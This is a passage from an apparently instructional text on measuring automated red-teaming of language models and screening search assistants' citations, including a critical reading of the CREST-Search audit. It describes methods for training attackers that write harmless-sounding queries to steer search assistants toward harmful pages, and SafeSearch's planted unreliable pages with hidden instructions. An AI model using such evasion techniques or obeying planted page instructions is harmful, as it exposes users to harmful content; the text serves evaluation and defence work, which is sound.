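Empty categories add nothing to the sum. The result is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if one category has everything. The Vendi score uses the same sum, with eigenvalues in place of shares.

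| 100 successes in four categories | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.12 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

The second set has full coverage only because of three queries, and its coverage would drop to 25% if those three were chance results or mislabelled. The third set covers only half of the four categories. Its entropy of 0.50 can't show this alone, because an uneven spread over all four could have the same entropy, so coverage and entropy work best together.

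Both depend on the labels. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each text three times and kept labels that at least two runs gave. Agreement between runs, where 1 means identical labels, was 0.96 for six broad classes of tactic, 0.90 for 34 techniques and 0.84 for 132 narrower types. Finer categories describe a set in more detail, but their labels are less reliable.

Coverage and entropy are the right measures for deciding what to test or fix next, because an empty category shows a specific gap. They can't reveal categories missing from the list itself. For example, a list of harms would probably leave out the searches that lead to impostor sites, because a request for a program's download page fits no category of harm.

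### Success against diversity

Testers want queries that are both successful and varied, but automated attackers tend to achieve one at the expense of the other. Hong and colleagues explained why in 2024. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by rewarding prompts that work. Once the attacker has found a few, repeating them is rewarded as much as finding new ones and is less risky. Keeping the attacker closer to the language model it started from made its prompts more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

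To make attacks more varied, curiosity-driven red teaming added a reward for prompts that differed from the attacker's earlier ones in wording, measured by self-BLEU, and in meaning, measured by cosine similarity. On a text-continuation task, the attacker succeeded about as often as attackers without this reward, and its prompts were more varied. Against chatbots, it also succeeded more often, apparently because it explored more.

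The diversity scores can be misleading. In one test, an attacker without the novelty reward had high embedding diversity, but few of its prompts drew strongly toxic replies. Hong and colleagues also used the same two kinds of score to reward the attacker and to measure its diversity, so some of the improvement may reflect skill at raising those scores rather than more varied prompts.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, reported that novelty rewards were hard to balance. Attackers either settled on a small set of similar prompts or wrote varied prompts that didn't work. The researchers used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to choose each option with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 4, 3 and 3, an attacker that only maximises reward would always choose the first,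 while a GFlowNet would choose them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The balance was still hard to strike because the result depends on how steeply the reward favours the best prompts. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, retraining the original model on all the good prompts from the first stage and weighting them equally.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, objected to how both of these methods define diversity, arguing that prompts can be far apart in embedding space and still use the same tactic or seek the same kind of harm. They instead trained several attackers to fill a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles. Their main measure, the QD-score, takes the best prompt in each filled cell and adds up a guard model's estimates of how likely the resulting exchanges are to be unsafe. The score rises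 when an attacker fills more cells or finds a higher-scoring prompt for a cell it has already filled.

Against three target models, attackers trained with GFlowNets filled 74% to 80% of the grid cells, while Wang and colleagues' attackers filled 96% to 98%. This supports the claim that varied embeddings don't guarantee varied tactics. It is weaker evidence that Wang and colleagues' method is more varied overall, because only their method was trained on the grid used for scoring.

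### How diversity changes during training

Tava tracked the narrowing of the attacker's prompts with a measure called "attack diversity retention", which compares the attacker with its untrained self. For each harmful request *b*, let *d_b*(*u*) be the mean cosine distance between the prompts that the attacker writes for that request after *u* training updates. Then

retention(*u*) = Σ *d_b*(*u*) / Σ *d_b*(0)

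where both sums run over the same requests. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original variety, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter.

Tava measured retention after each of 24 updates, using eight prompts for each of 26 requests. In the first run, the early rise was gone by the ninth update, when retention was 0.98. Retention then declined unevenly, falling to 0.66 at update 16, returning to 0.83 at update 18, and ending at 0.64.

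| At the end of training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Retention, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Prompt length, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Near-duplicates (and share at the start) | 21% (4.5%) | 19% (3%) | 13% (0%) |

The prompts grew longer during training, and longer prompts tend to be closer together. Comparing prompts of similar length removes about a fifth of the apparent loss, but it may not remove all of the effect of length, because the longest group had no upper limit. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing low retention in all three runs, which may make the final values look slightly worse than they would have with a fixed stopping point.

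Tava also sorted the successful prompts into seven families of tactics plus "other". In the first run, normalised entropy was between 0.47 and 0.74 over the first 20 updates but fell below 0.4 over the last four, when a single family accounted for about four-fifths of successes. In the other two runs it never fell below 0.47. All three attackers had lost a similar amount of embedding distance, so the retention figure alone wouldn't have shown that only one had come to rely so heavily on one family.

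### Sets with different numbers of successes

Coverage rises with the number of successes even if the method stays the same, so a method that succeeds more often looks more varied than it is. Suppose that every success is equally likely to fall into any of ten categories. Ten successes would cover 6.5 categories on average, while 100 would almost certainly cover all ten.

The usual solution is to compare random subsets of equal size, as with self-BLEU. Hong and colleagues drew 100 subsets of 100 successful prompts and averaged the scores. Damianakis and Psounis made the subsets as large as the smallest set in each comparison and averaged over all possible subsets, or over 5,000 random ones when there were too many.

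Comparing equal-sized subsets doesn't help much if one method has very few successes. With only eight or ten queries in each subset, coverage largely reflects how many labels each query receives. A method that combines the same five tactics in every prompt can then seem to cover more than a method that uses a different tactic each time. The comparison also leaves out how many failures each method finds, which matters to a system's owner too. It is best to report both the number of successes from a fixed number of attempts and the diversity of equal-sized subsets.

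### Scoring with the list that produced the queries

Suppose a program writes 100 queries for each of 14 harm categories, and the tester then reports coverage of the same 14. Coverage will be close to 100% if the program followed its instructions and most kinds of query sometimes succeed. This figure doesn't measure coverage of harms outside the list, because the same 14 categories were used for both writing and scoring.

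The tester should at least label the queries again without looking at the intended category. Damianakis and Psounis did this for successful texts that a language model had written to use requested tactics. Only 73% contained the specific type of tactic requested, and 85% belonged to the right broad class. Relying on the intended labels would have put many of the texts in the wrong category.

Wang and colleagues also had a second language model relabel the attack styles after training. Their method's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed ahead of the other methods' scores, so the lead probably didn't come from the quirks of one judge. The method could still have gained an advantage from the list of 11 styles, because the second judge used the same list.

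Testing for that requires a measure that doesn't use the list, or a list that someone else drew up. Damianakis and Psounis built their method around a published list of 34 techniques. In subsets of equal size, its successful attacks covered 22.9 techniques on average, against 20.4 for the nearest competitor. On the Vendi score, which doesn't use the list, the two tied with one encoder and the competitor led with the other. On harder cases, where a standard attack had failed, the list-based method led on both kinds of measure, which is more convincing evidence of variety than coverage alone.

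### A minimal set of measures

A tester can cover most of these problems with four entries, all but the first calculated on successful queries in equal subsets.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, successes and exact duplicates | Diversity scores that rest on a handful of successes | The rule for counting a success |
| Self-BLEU | Repeated phrases and shared templates | Its settings, and the typical length of the queries |
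| Mean cosine distance | One request in many wordings | The encoder and its version, and any words replaced with placeholders |
| Coverage and normalised entropy | Missing harms or tactics, and reliance on one of them | The list, who or what did the labelling, and whether the list guided the writing |

The compression ratio can replace self-BLEU for sets of tens of thousands of queries. The Vendi score is worth adding when the mean distance is moderate, because the set could be either broadly varied or made up of a few clusters of near-copies.

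## Reading a published audit of four search assistants

Ou and colleagues measured success, query toxicity and diversity in one audit, so their paper is useful for practising the checks described so far. They posted it in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and it later appeared with the same abstract on the programme of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Their method, CREST-Search, uses a language model to write search queries that sound harmless, then checks whether search assistants cite harmful pages in reply. Their main result is that 80.5% of the queries succeeded.

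### How the audit worked

The researchers tested the search versions of four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the models without a system prompt, the instructions an operator normally gives an assistant, so a finished product might behave differently. They looked for five kinds of harmful content: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Their three query-writing strategies change a query's vocabulary or framing so that it steers the search towards bad pages without sounding harmful.

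The work had three stages:

1. **Collecting examples.** A language model wrote queries, and GPT-4o's search version answered them. If the detectors found nothing harmful in the cited pages, another model suggested a revision, for up to ten rounds.
2. **Training.** The researchers discarded duplicates and failures, then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the queries that had worked.
3. **Testing.** The trained model wrote 100 queries for each combination of harm and strategy, or 1,500 in all. The researchers ran each query three times.

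The training set contains 1,431 queries. The paper calls it balanced, although the fifteen combinations range from 53 to 127 queries. It also describes harassment and hate as the slightly larger categories, but its counts show that violence is the largest, with 351 queries compared with 301 for harassment and 274 for hate. This probably matters little to the results, but adding up a paper's tables is a quick way to check how well the text matches them.

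Two detectors judged the answers and the cited pages, and a query succeeded if either detector flagged the answer or a cited page. Three detectors judged the queries, and a query counted as toxic if any of them flagged it. For comparison, the researchers tested four existing sets of prompts. Three contain harmful questions or requests, and the fourth, UAT, adds machine-generated text to harmful requests to stop a chatbot from refusing them.

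| Queries | Triggered a flagged risk | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 5.2% | 87.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 5.7% | 49.9% |
| DangerousQA | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| HarmBench | 11.6% | 53.8% |
| CREST-Search | 80.5% | 23.6% |

CREST-Search succeeded about seven times as often as the best of the other methods, and its queries were less than half as toxic as those of any other method. Its success rate ranged from 75.4% for hate to 85.8% for sexual content. The three strategies had similar success rates of 78.9%, 80.8% and 81.6%. With 500 queries per strategy, chance alone could explain the differences.

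### What the 80.5% counts

Ou and colleagues report that 89.3% of the risks involved a citation, and in 74.7% the citation was harmful but the answer was benign. Subtraction gives the remaining shares, and multiplying by 80.5% converts them to shares of all queries.

| Where the detectors found harm | Share of risks | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages only | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| Cited pages and answer | 14.6% | 11.8% |
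| Answer only | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| Total | 100% | 80.5% |

Therefore, for about 20% of the queries, a detector flagged what the assistants wrote. Treating the 80.5% as the rate of harmful answers would overstate that rate by a factor of four.

The 80.5% success rate also depends on how the researchers combined the three runs of each query, which they don't specify in their description of the experiment. If one success in three was enough, and the runs were independent, a 42% chance of success per run would produce that rate. If a query needed two successes, the chance per run would have to be about 72%. In practice, an assistant will often find the same pages each time, so the choice probably makes less difference than these numbers suggest. Averaging over all the runs would avoid the problem.

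The number of cited pages matters in a similar way. A prompt succeeds if the detectors flag even one cited page, so an assistant that cites ten pages has more chances to fail than one that cites three, even if its pages are no worse. The two Gemini models had higher risk rates on average than the two GPT models, and Ou and colleagues suggest that Google's powerful search engine is partly responsible. That may be right, but Gemini could also have cited more pages. Reporting the share of cited pages that were flagged, as well as the share of queries that led to a flagged page, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

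### Two versions of the diversity score

In the first version of the paper, CREST-Search has a diversity score of 0.82, the highest of the five sets, which the researchers present as the best result. But they call the measure self-BLEU, on which a higher value means less varied wording. The CREST-Search queries were the least varied if the column contains self-BLEU, but if it contains 1 minus self-BLEU, they were the most varied and only the label is wrong.

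UAT usually attaches the same text to many different requests, which should raise its self-BLEU, and its score of 0.77 is the second highest. This is weak evidence for the first reading.

In the second version, lower scores are better, and CREST-Search ranks second with 0.59. Reversing the scale can't explain this change, because it would have turned the earlier 0.82 into 0.18. The scores from the paper's ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time, are just as puzzling. The ablation compares the trained model with an ordinary language model given either no examples ("zero-shot") or a few successful ones ("few-shot").

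| Query writer | Diversity score, first version | Diversity score, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Few-shot | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Trained | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The zero-shot score barely moved between versions, while the trained model's score fell by 0.23. Reversing the scale alone doesn't explain this, because it would have moved the zero-shot score from 0.44 to 0.56. The trained model's query toxicity is 23.6% in both versions, so the queries were probably the same and the calculation changed. The description of the measure doesn't give the n-gram lengths, the smoothing or the number of texts compared, and a change in any of these could be responsible.

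The second version still describes the trained model's queries as the most diverse of the three. The model's score is now the middle one, so this can't be true whether a higher or a lower score means more diversity.

These figures don't show whether the queries are varied, and finding out would require scoring them again with stated settings. The success rates are some evidence that the 80.5% doesn't rest on a single weakness, since the rate was at least 73% for every combination of harm and strategy. But each combination could still consist of a hundred similar queries.

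### Toxicity and success in the ablation

The ablation suggests that lower toxicity makes queries less effective, even though the comparison with the four older sets appears to show the opposite.

| Query writer | Success rate | Query toxicity | Cost per 100 queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.1% | 7.68% | $4.10 | 128.5 seconds |
| Few-shot | 49.3% | 12.2% | $2.70 | 89.1 seconds |
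| Trained | 80.5% | 23.6% | $1.50 | 49.6 seconds |

The least toxic queries were the least successful, and toxicity rose roughly in line with success. Ou and colleagues say the untrained models' queries were less toxic largely because most of them failed. This explanation is a little odd, because the detectors scored the query's words, which don't depend on what the search finds. More likely, queries that name a harmful subject more openly are both easier to flag and more likely to find pages about it, so training on successful queries would favour them.

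Greater toxicity can't explain the whole improvement. Even if every successful zero-shot query had passed the toxicity detectors, only 31.1% of the zero-shot queries would have both passed and succeeded. At least 56.9% (80.5% - 23.6%) of the trained model's queries must have done both. Training therefore made inoffensive queries more successful too.

The last two columns leave it unclear whether failed queries were revised. According to the paper, the trained model can write effective queries in a single step, without repeated revision. Yet the zero-shot model took more than twice as long per query, which is hard to explain unless failed queries were revised. If the trained model's queries were also revised, 80.5% is the share that worked within several attempts, while the questions in the older sets were not revised. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of attempts.

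It is also unclear how much the revisions helped. For harassment, raising the limit from one round to ten increased the success rate from 34.6% to 73.8%. But ten fresh queries, each with a 34.6% chance of success, would succeed at least once 98.6% of the time if the attempts were independent. Some targets are presumably harder than others, so the real figure would be lower. To show that the feedback helped, the researchers would need to compare ten rounds of revision with ten new queries for the same target.

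### Baselines built for chatbots

The four older prompt sets were weak baselines for CREST-Search. Their creators wanted to make a chatbot generate harmful text, so many of the prompts ask for it openly. An assistant often refuses such a request, and a refusal usually cites nothing. The sets' low success rates may therefore reflect refusals more than the quality of the pages a search would have found.

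Tests designed for search already existed. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, measured how often AI search products quote malicious content or cite malicious sites. Ou and colleagues cite that paper but don't use it as a baseline. They also cite *SafeSearch* (2025), an automated test with 300 cases in five risk categories, including misinformation and hostile instructions hidden in retrieved material. It covers 17 language models in three kinds of search agent, and the highest success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini. That rate doesn't show that SafeSearch is a stronger method than CREST-Search, because SafeSearch ran its tests in a sandbox and counted different failures. Running the SafeSearch and CREST-Search queries on the same assistants, with the same rule for success, would have been much more informative than a comparison with HarmBench.

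### Ordinary queries as a control

The audit also lacks a control group of ordinary queries on the same subjects. Someone who looks up a famous battle will find pages that describe people being killed, and the paper's definition of violent content includes depictions of death and severe injury. The adversarial wording would account for most of the 80.9% success rate in that category if ordinary queries about violence led to flagged pages 10% of the time, but it would add little if they did so 70% of the time.

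Detector errors make a control more important. Suppose the two detectors together wrongly flag 5% of harmless pages, and an assistant cites ten pages per answer. If the errors are independent, about 40% of answers would cite at least one flagged page even if every page were harmless. The low rates for the older sets don't rule this out, because an assistant that refuses a request cites no pages that the detectors could wrongly flag.

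A small study of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results, suggests what a control could show. For *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers typed the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts, half of them adult posts, into Google by hand on 2 April 2026. Google produced a summary for 190 of the 500 adult-post titles, and none of those summaries cited adult Reddit content. Many of the titles read like ordinary queries without their pictures, so the study is fairly close to a test of inoffensive queries whose natural results include adult pages.

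With no failures in 190 summaries, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%. This is compatible with the 85.8% that Ou and colleagues found for sexual content, because the summaries came from a different product and a single website, and nobody had worded the titles to evade moderation. The result suggests that the failure rate for ordinary queries can be close to zero in some categories. If so, adversarial wording would account for nearly all the failures in those categories. The rate for violence or self-harm could be very different, so a control has to cover each category separately.

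### Checking the detectors

The published success rate measures how often a detector flagged pages, and some flagged pages may be harmless. A detector might flag a news report of an attack, a page on suicide prevention, or a useful article with an abusive comment at the bottom. People would have to read some of the pages to find out how many flags were justified.

A modest sample would be enough. Suppose people checked 200 randomly chosen successful queries and found that 150 had led to something harmful. Then about 60% of all queries (75% of 80.5%) would have a confirmed harm, with a margin of roughly five percentage points. Sampling queries is better than sampling pages, because a query with one false alarm and one truly harmful page still counts as a success. As with query toxicity, the sample should also include some results that no detector flagged.

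Another problem is that the audit used the same detector at several stages. OpenAI's moderation model helped select the training queries and judge the final results, and it was one of the three detectors that scored query toxicity. If it tends to flag harmless pages on some subject, queries on that subject will look successful. The trained model will learn to write more of them, and the final test will count the same mistakes as successes.

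Relabelling the pages with a detector that wasn't used in training would show how much this matters. When a second model relabelled Wang and colleagues' results, their scores fell by at most 10%, but the drop could be larger here because pages are longer and messier than prompts. An independent detector might still share some errors with the first, so it can't replace the human sample.

### What the audit still supports

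The paper doesn't report success rates separately for toxic and non-toxic queries, but the published totals are enough to calculate a minimum for the non-toxic ones. Even if every query flagged as toxic had succeeded, the other successes would make up 56.9% of all queries. So more than half of the queries got past all three toxicity detectors and led to a flagged answer or page.

The same reasoning applies to the cases in which only a citation was harmful. They made up 60.1% of the queries, and at most 23.6% of the queries can have been toxic. So for at least 36.5%, no detector flagged the query or the answer, but at least one flagged a cited page. An operator who ran these detectors only on the query and the answer would have missed all of them. This is the strongest result in the audit, and it doesn't depend on the diversity scores or the choice of baselines. It does depend on the detectors'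 flags, and human review could lower the figure considerably.

The audit also suggests that relying on a single test set can understate risk. Someone who had tested these assistants only with HarmBench would have reported a failure rate of 11.6% and might have thought the remaining risk was small. CREST-Search shows that other queries can trigger many more flags, whatever the reason for HarmBench's low rate.

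The 80.5% isn't an estimate of how often people meet harmful pages in normal use, because the researchers trained a model to find failures and ordinary users aren't trying to find them. The five categories also don't cover malware, fraud or impostor sites. The paper's introduction mentions low-credibility pages as a risk, but the detectors checked for offensive or disturbing content, so the results can't show how often the assistants cited unreliable pages.

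The exact figures are also out of date. According to the conference page's plain-language summary, current systems can still be manipulated in this way, but the makers of the tested models have since been retiring them. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* to developers gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT-4o search models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached its shutdown date on 1 June, according to the AI Tools History Archive. A new team could put the same queries to current assistants, but it couldn't repeat the original audit. Any difference in the results might come from the model, the search engine, the safety filters or changes to the web.

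### The suggested fixes

Ou and colleagues suggest two defences. An operator could check web addresses and page content before the assistant cites them, or a developer could train the assistant on the adversarial queries so that it handles them better. They say the checks would likely slow answers and the training would likely make responses to harmless questions less helpful, but they didn't test either defence. They also recommend running automated red teaming continuously as part of deployment.

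The results support the page checks, since most of the flagged harm was in the pages. The case for training is weaker. Karne's retrained guard flagged far more harmless requests until its training data included harmless examples with similar wording. An assistant trained only on successful adversarial queries could likewise refuse harmless questions phrased the same way, so it would probably need harmless examples too. *SafeSearch* reports that reminding its search agents to be careful gave only limited protection.

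Anyone who tests the page checks will need different detectors from the two used in this audit. If an operator removes every page that those two flag, and the tester then uses them to measure citation risk, the measured risk will fall to zero, even if the detectors flagged hundreds of harmless pages and missed the most harmful ones.

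## Screening web addresses and pages before they are cited

Search assistants sometimes cite harmful pages even when the query was not designed to make them do so. An operator can screen addresses and pages before the assistant uses them. How much screening is worthwhile depends partly on how often harmful pages turn up in ordinary searches.

### How often bad pages turn up

Luo and colleagues started with harmful sites and worked backwards to queries that might lead to them. They collected 24,037 addresses from three public threat databases, kept the live sites that they could confirm as malicious, and picked 100 at random. GPT-4o then chose five keywords for each site from its title and headings. The researchers put three kinds of query to seven AI search products:

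- 100 lists of keywords
- 100 natural questions, which GPT-4o wrote from the keywords
- 457 web addresses that the products had returned earlier

Overall, 47% of the responses were risky, and 34% cited harmful content directly in the answer. The revised paper replaces the high, medium and low risk levels with three types. The answer cites a malicious site without a warning in "main" risk and with a warning in "warning" risk, while in "source" risk the site appears only in the longer list of pages accessed.

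A search assistant can retrieve many risky addresses but cite few of them. ChatGPT Search found about three risky addresses per keyword list, more than most of the other products, but cited only 13% of them in its answers. Perplexity Pro found fewer and cited 71%. Doubao, a Chinese assistant, cited 68%, mostly with a warning.

Natural questions were safer than keyword lists on most products. On ChatGPT Search, risky responses fell from 61 to 40 out of 100. Two Chinese products, Doubao and Kimi, did worse with natural questions. They refused some single words, such as "gambling", but answered when the same word appeared in an ordinary question. Entering an address directly was especially risky. Grok had listed 49 malicious addresses among its sources but not in its answers. When the researchers entered these addresses as queries, 48 appeared in the answers.

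Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries that had no connection with known bad sites through six AI search products and through Google and Bing. Most of the queries were topics trending in July and August 2025 or related questions. The researchers looked up every domain on VirusTotal, which combines reports from 97 security vendors, and counted it as malicious if at least two vendors flagged it. Only 439 of the 125,555 domains (0.35%) met this test.

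*SafeSearch* provides a third estimate, which covers low-quality pages. GPT-4.1 wrote one plausible query for each of 1,000 invented users, and the researchers collected up to ten Google results per query. GPT-4.1 then judged 380 of the 8,933 results to be probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

| Study | Queries | What counted as bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
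| Luo and colleagues | Based on 100 known malicious sites | Malicious sites, such as phishing and malware | 47% of responses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly trending topics and related questions | Domains flagged by two or more vendors | 0.35% of domains |
| *SafeSearch* | Everyday questions | Probable content farms | 4.3% of results |

The first two rows differ mainly because Luo and colleagues chose queries that lead to known bad sites. The units also differ, since one study counted responses and the other counted domains. The AI products in Zhang and colleagues' study cited 3.4 domains per answer on average. If each domain had a 0.35% chance of being malicious, about 1% of answers would cite at least one malicious domain. The true share is probably lower, because safe, popular sites such as Wikipedia count only once among the 125,555 domains but appear in many answers.

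The 0.35% includes only sites that security vendors already knew about, so a scam site that opened the day before would count as safe. The *SafeSearch* figure has a different weakness because it depends on one model's judgment of what a content farm is.

It is unclear whether AI search is safer than traditional search. In Zhang and colleagues' data, between 0.23% and 0.34% of the domains cited by each AI product were malicious, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. Luo and colleagues later tested 40 new queries, and Google and Bing returned malicious addresses more often than any AI product did. But the researchers had already reported the malicious addresses from their first test to the AI companies, which had started to fix the problem. Google and Bing also returned about 18 links per query, while the AI answers cited about five, so the traditional engines had more chances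 to include a malicious one.

### Block lists and reputation services

The simplest check compares each address with a list of known harmful sites, which adds very little time. A reputation service such as VirusTotal combines many such lists, so the operator must decide how many vendors have to agree that an address is harmful.

Even a short blocklist can remove a large share of the appearances of known malicious domains. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a tenth of the malicious domains (about 44) accounted for 59% of such appearances. Different search engines also tended to return the same malicious domains for the same query, so a shared list could protect the users of several products. All 100 of Luo and colleagues' test sites came from public threat databases, so any product that checked those databases could have recognised them.

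The main weakness of blocklists is delay, because someone has to find and report a harmful site, and often someone else has to confirm the report, before a list can block it. Phishing sites change so quickly that Luo and colleagues finished their tests within five days of collecting the data. Lists also fill up with old entries. Luo and colleagues started with 24,037 addresses, and only 791 passed their automated checks, which required a working page and a valid security certificate, among other things.

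Lists also work poorly for sites that host other people's pages. According to *SafeSearch*, the code that cost a developer $2,500 came from an unreliable page on GitHub, where millions of programmers share their work. Blocking all of GitHub would make a programming assistant much less useful, so the list has to name individual pages. An attacker can replace a page more easily than a whole domain.

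The page the operator checks may also differ from the one the user opens. Some assistants answer from a saved copy, and the live page can later change or disappear. Checking the address again when the user clicks it would help.

### Classifiers that judge the address

A classifier can flag a new site before anyone has reported it. Luo and colleagues trained one using XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Their classifier uses 15 features, including the length of the address, whether the domain name contains a hyphen, how old the domain is and whether the page disables right-clicking. Most come from the address or the domain's records, but a few require the page's code.

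Each feature is a reasonable clue, since phishing sites tend to be new and often have long, cluttered addresses, but many harmless pages have these features too. For example, the classifier treats any address of 54 characters or more as suspicious, and an ordinary news article's address can easily be longer.

The first version of the paper reported that a defence using this classifier dealt with about 83% of high-risk responses but wrongly flagged 34.42% of harmless addresses. In the revised paper, the researchers tested the classifier on 204 addresses from 46 AI answers that had cited malicious sites without a warning. It caught all 83 malicious addresses, as a classifier that flagged everything would, but it also flagged 83 of the 121 harmless ones (69%).

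The change from 34% to 69% shows that a false positive rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test set. The harmless addresses in the second test came from the same answers as the malicious ones, and many probably concerned similar subjects, such as cryptocurrency wallets. The classifier may also have learned to treat newer addresses as suspicious, because its phishing training examples came from a current database and its legitimate ones came from a collection described in 2016.

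General language models don't reliably screen web addresses. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 of them on 61,845 cases in which a malicious address had a disguised subdomain, path or parameter, and the models often accepted these addresses. The paper also proposes a small classifier trained for this task, but doesn't test it on disguises outside the limited set used to develop it.

### Classifiers that read the page

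A page classifier can use evidence that isn't in the address, such as a login form that imitates a bank's, but it is slower than checking the address.

The revised paper by Luo and colleagues compares the XGBoost classifier with two detectors that use page content. PhishLLM, an existing tool, identifies which brand a page claims to represent and whether it asks for login details. HtmlLLM, the researchers' own detector, uses GPT-4.1 to judge from the address and the page's code whether the page is malicious.

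Each detector served as a tool for an agent, also based on GPT-4.1, that revised the search product's finished answer. The agent worked in three steps:

1. It compared the answer with descriptions of six risks (phishing, malware, scams, spam, fake news and illegal content) and added warnings or safer alternatives.
2. It ran the detector on each cited address, paying special attention to suspicious sites that claimed to be official.
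3. It combined the results into a new answer and listed the addresses it considered safe.

| Detector | Malicious addresses caught, of 83 | Harmless addresses flagged, of 121 | Risky answers corrected, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 83 | 83 | 46 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 | 13 | 36 |
| PhishLLM | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| None (instructions only) | - | - | 17 |

HtmlLLM offers the best balance, catching 81% of the malicious addresses and flagging 11% of the harmless ones. An answer counted as "corrected" if it had cited a malicious site without a warning and now included one, so it could still contain the link. An operator could exclude malicious pages by running the same detector before the assistant writes its answer.

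Luo and colleagues attribute PhishLLM's poor result to the test set, in which about half of the malicious sites weren't phishing sites. This is only part of the explanation, because PhishLLM caught just two malicious sites in all and so missed at least 40 of the about 42 phishing sites. The agent also corrected fewer answers with PhishLLM than with no detector, perhaps because it relied on the tool when the tool wrongly cleared a site.

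When a detector wrongly flagged a genuine official site, the agent sometimes restored it from its own knowledge, especially for software downloads and cryptocurrency. The table may therefore overstate how many good links the final answers lost. But the agent can make this correction only if the model already has information about the brand.

In ordinary use, a much larger share of HtmlLLM's flags would be wrong, because malicious addresses are far rarer than in the test, where they made up 41%. Suppose an operator applied it to 100,000 addresses, of which 350 were malicious, similar to the rate that Zhang and colleagues found. With the same error rates, it would catch about 280 of them and flag about 10,700 harmless addresses, so 97% of the flags would be wrong. The false positive rate might be lower in practice, since the test's harmless addresses came from risky answers and were probably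 harder than average to classify. But even at 1%, more than three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. That many false flags might be acceptable if a flag only led to a second check, but it would be hard to justify deleting pages automatically.

### Pages that mislead without being malicious

Some pages give false or dangerous advice without containing malware or imitating anyone. The main experiment in *SafeSearch* tested how assistants respond to such pages, and to pages with hidden instructions or advertising. The researchers added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to about five genuine search results, then checked whether the assistant's answer had the harmful effect the page was designed to produce.

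Without the added page, the answers had that effect in fewer than 1% of runs on average, so the page caused nearly all the failures. Models differed greatly. When they could decide what to search for, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 78% of runs and GPT-5 in 5%. Both models date from 2025, so newer assistants may resist such pages better.

The researchers tried two defences. Reminding the assistant that some websites are unreliable had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini check each page before the assistant saw it roughly halved the failure rate, although this filter caught only 44% of the unreliable pages. The same model relied on bad pages when answering a question but could recognise some of them when that was its only task, which is a good reason to screen pages in a separate step.

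The filter might do worse against a determined attacker. Most of the pages it caught were fairly obvious, because the researchers hadn't told the page writer to hide anything. In another test, when they asked for more persuasive pages, assistants failed more often.

Searching more also helped. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 50% of runs when it was required to search three times, and in 37% when it was required to search nine times. However, only the first search returned an unreliable page. On the real web, later searches could return more bad pages.

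HtmlLLM reads the page's code and the *SafeSearch* filter reads extracted text, so both could miss a violent photograph with an innocent caption. An operator who wants to prevent harmful images from being cited must also run an image classifier on every image a reader would see.

### Pages that discuss harm without promoting it

Running an existing toxicity filter on page text can remove useful pages and keep dangerous ones. The following examples show why.

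| Page | Likely toxicity score | Suitable to cite? |
|---|---|---|
| A news report that quotes a racist threat | High | Usually |
| A support forum where people repeat the abuse they received | High | Often |
| A calm guide for people worried about a suicidal friend | Low | Yes |
| A polite advertisement for a fake cancer cure | Low | No |
| An imitation of a software publisher's download page | Low | No |

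A reporter or a victim may have good reason to quote offensive words. Swindlers want readers to trust them, so they usually write politely.

Using harm categories instead of toxicity solves some of these problems but can create another. A classifier for self-harm content may flag the guide about a suicidal friend because of its subject. A policy has to distinguish content that describes harm from content that encourages it or explains how to do it.

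HtmlLLM's instructions are meant to make this distinction for malicious sites. Under them, the model shouldn't label a page malicious merely because it is a forum or discusses a sensitive topic such as security, and it needs clear evidence, such as a fake login form. An operator could write similar instructions for violence or self-harm, having the model check whether a page encourages the act, explains how to do it or directs readers to help. Luo and colleagues tested only the detection of malicious sites, so their 11% false positive rate is weak evidence of how well this would work for other subjects.

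They argue that a few false positives do little damage, because other harmless pages remain available. That is probably true for a question about train times, but it is less convincing for sensitive subjects, where the errors are likely to fall on similar pages. A filter that reacts to the word "suicide" could remove every prevention page and leave only pages that avoid the word. Since AI answers cite only three or four domains on average, losing even one good source can matter.

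A tester can look for this problem by collecting harmless news, support and prevention pages on each sensitive subject and reporting the false positive rate for each group. An average over all web pages would hide the problem, because such pages are a tiny share of the web. Scoring an article separately from its readers' comments also helps, so that one abusive comment doesn't get a useful article removed.

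### Source credibility ratings

Unlike the other checks, credibility ratings indicate whether a publisher is usually accurate. Zhang and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news and media sites and converted the scores to a scale from -10 (least factual) to 10 (most factual).

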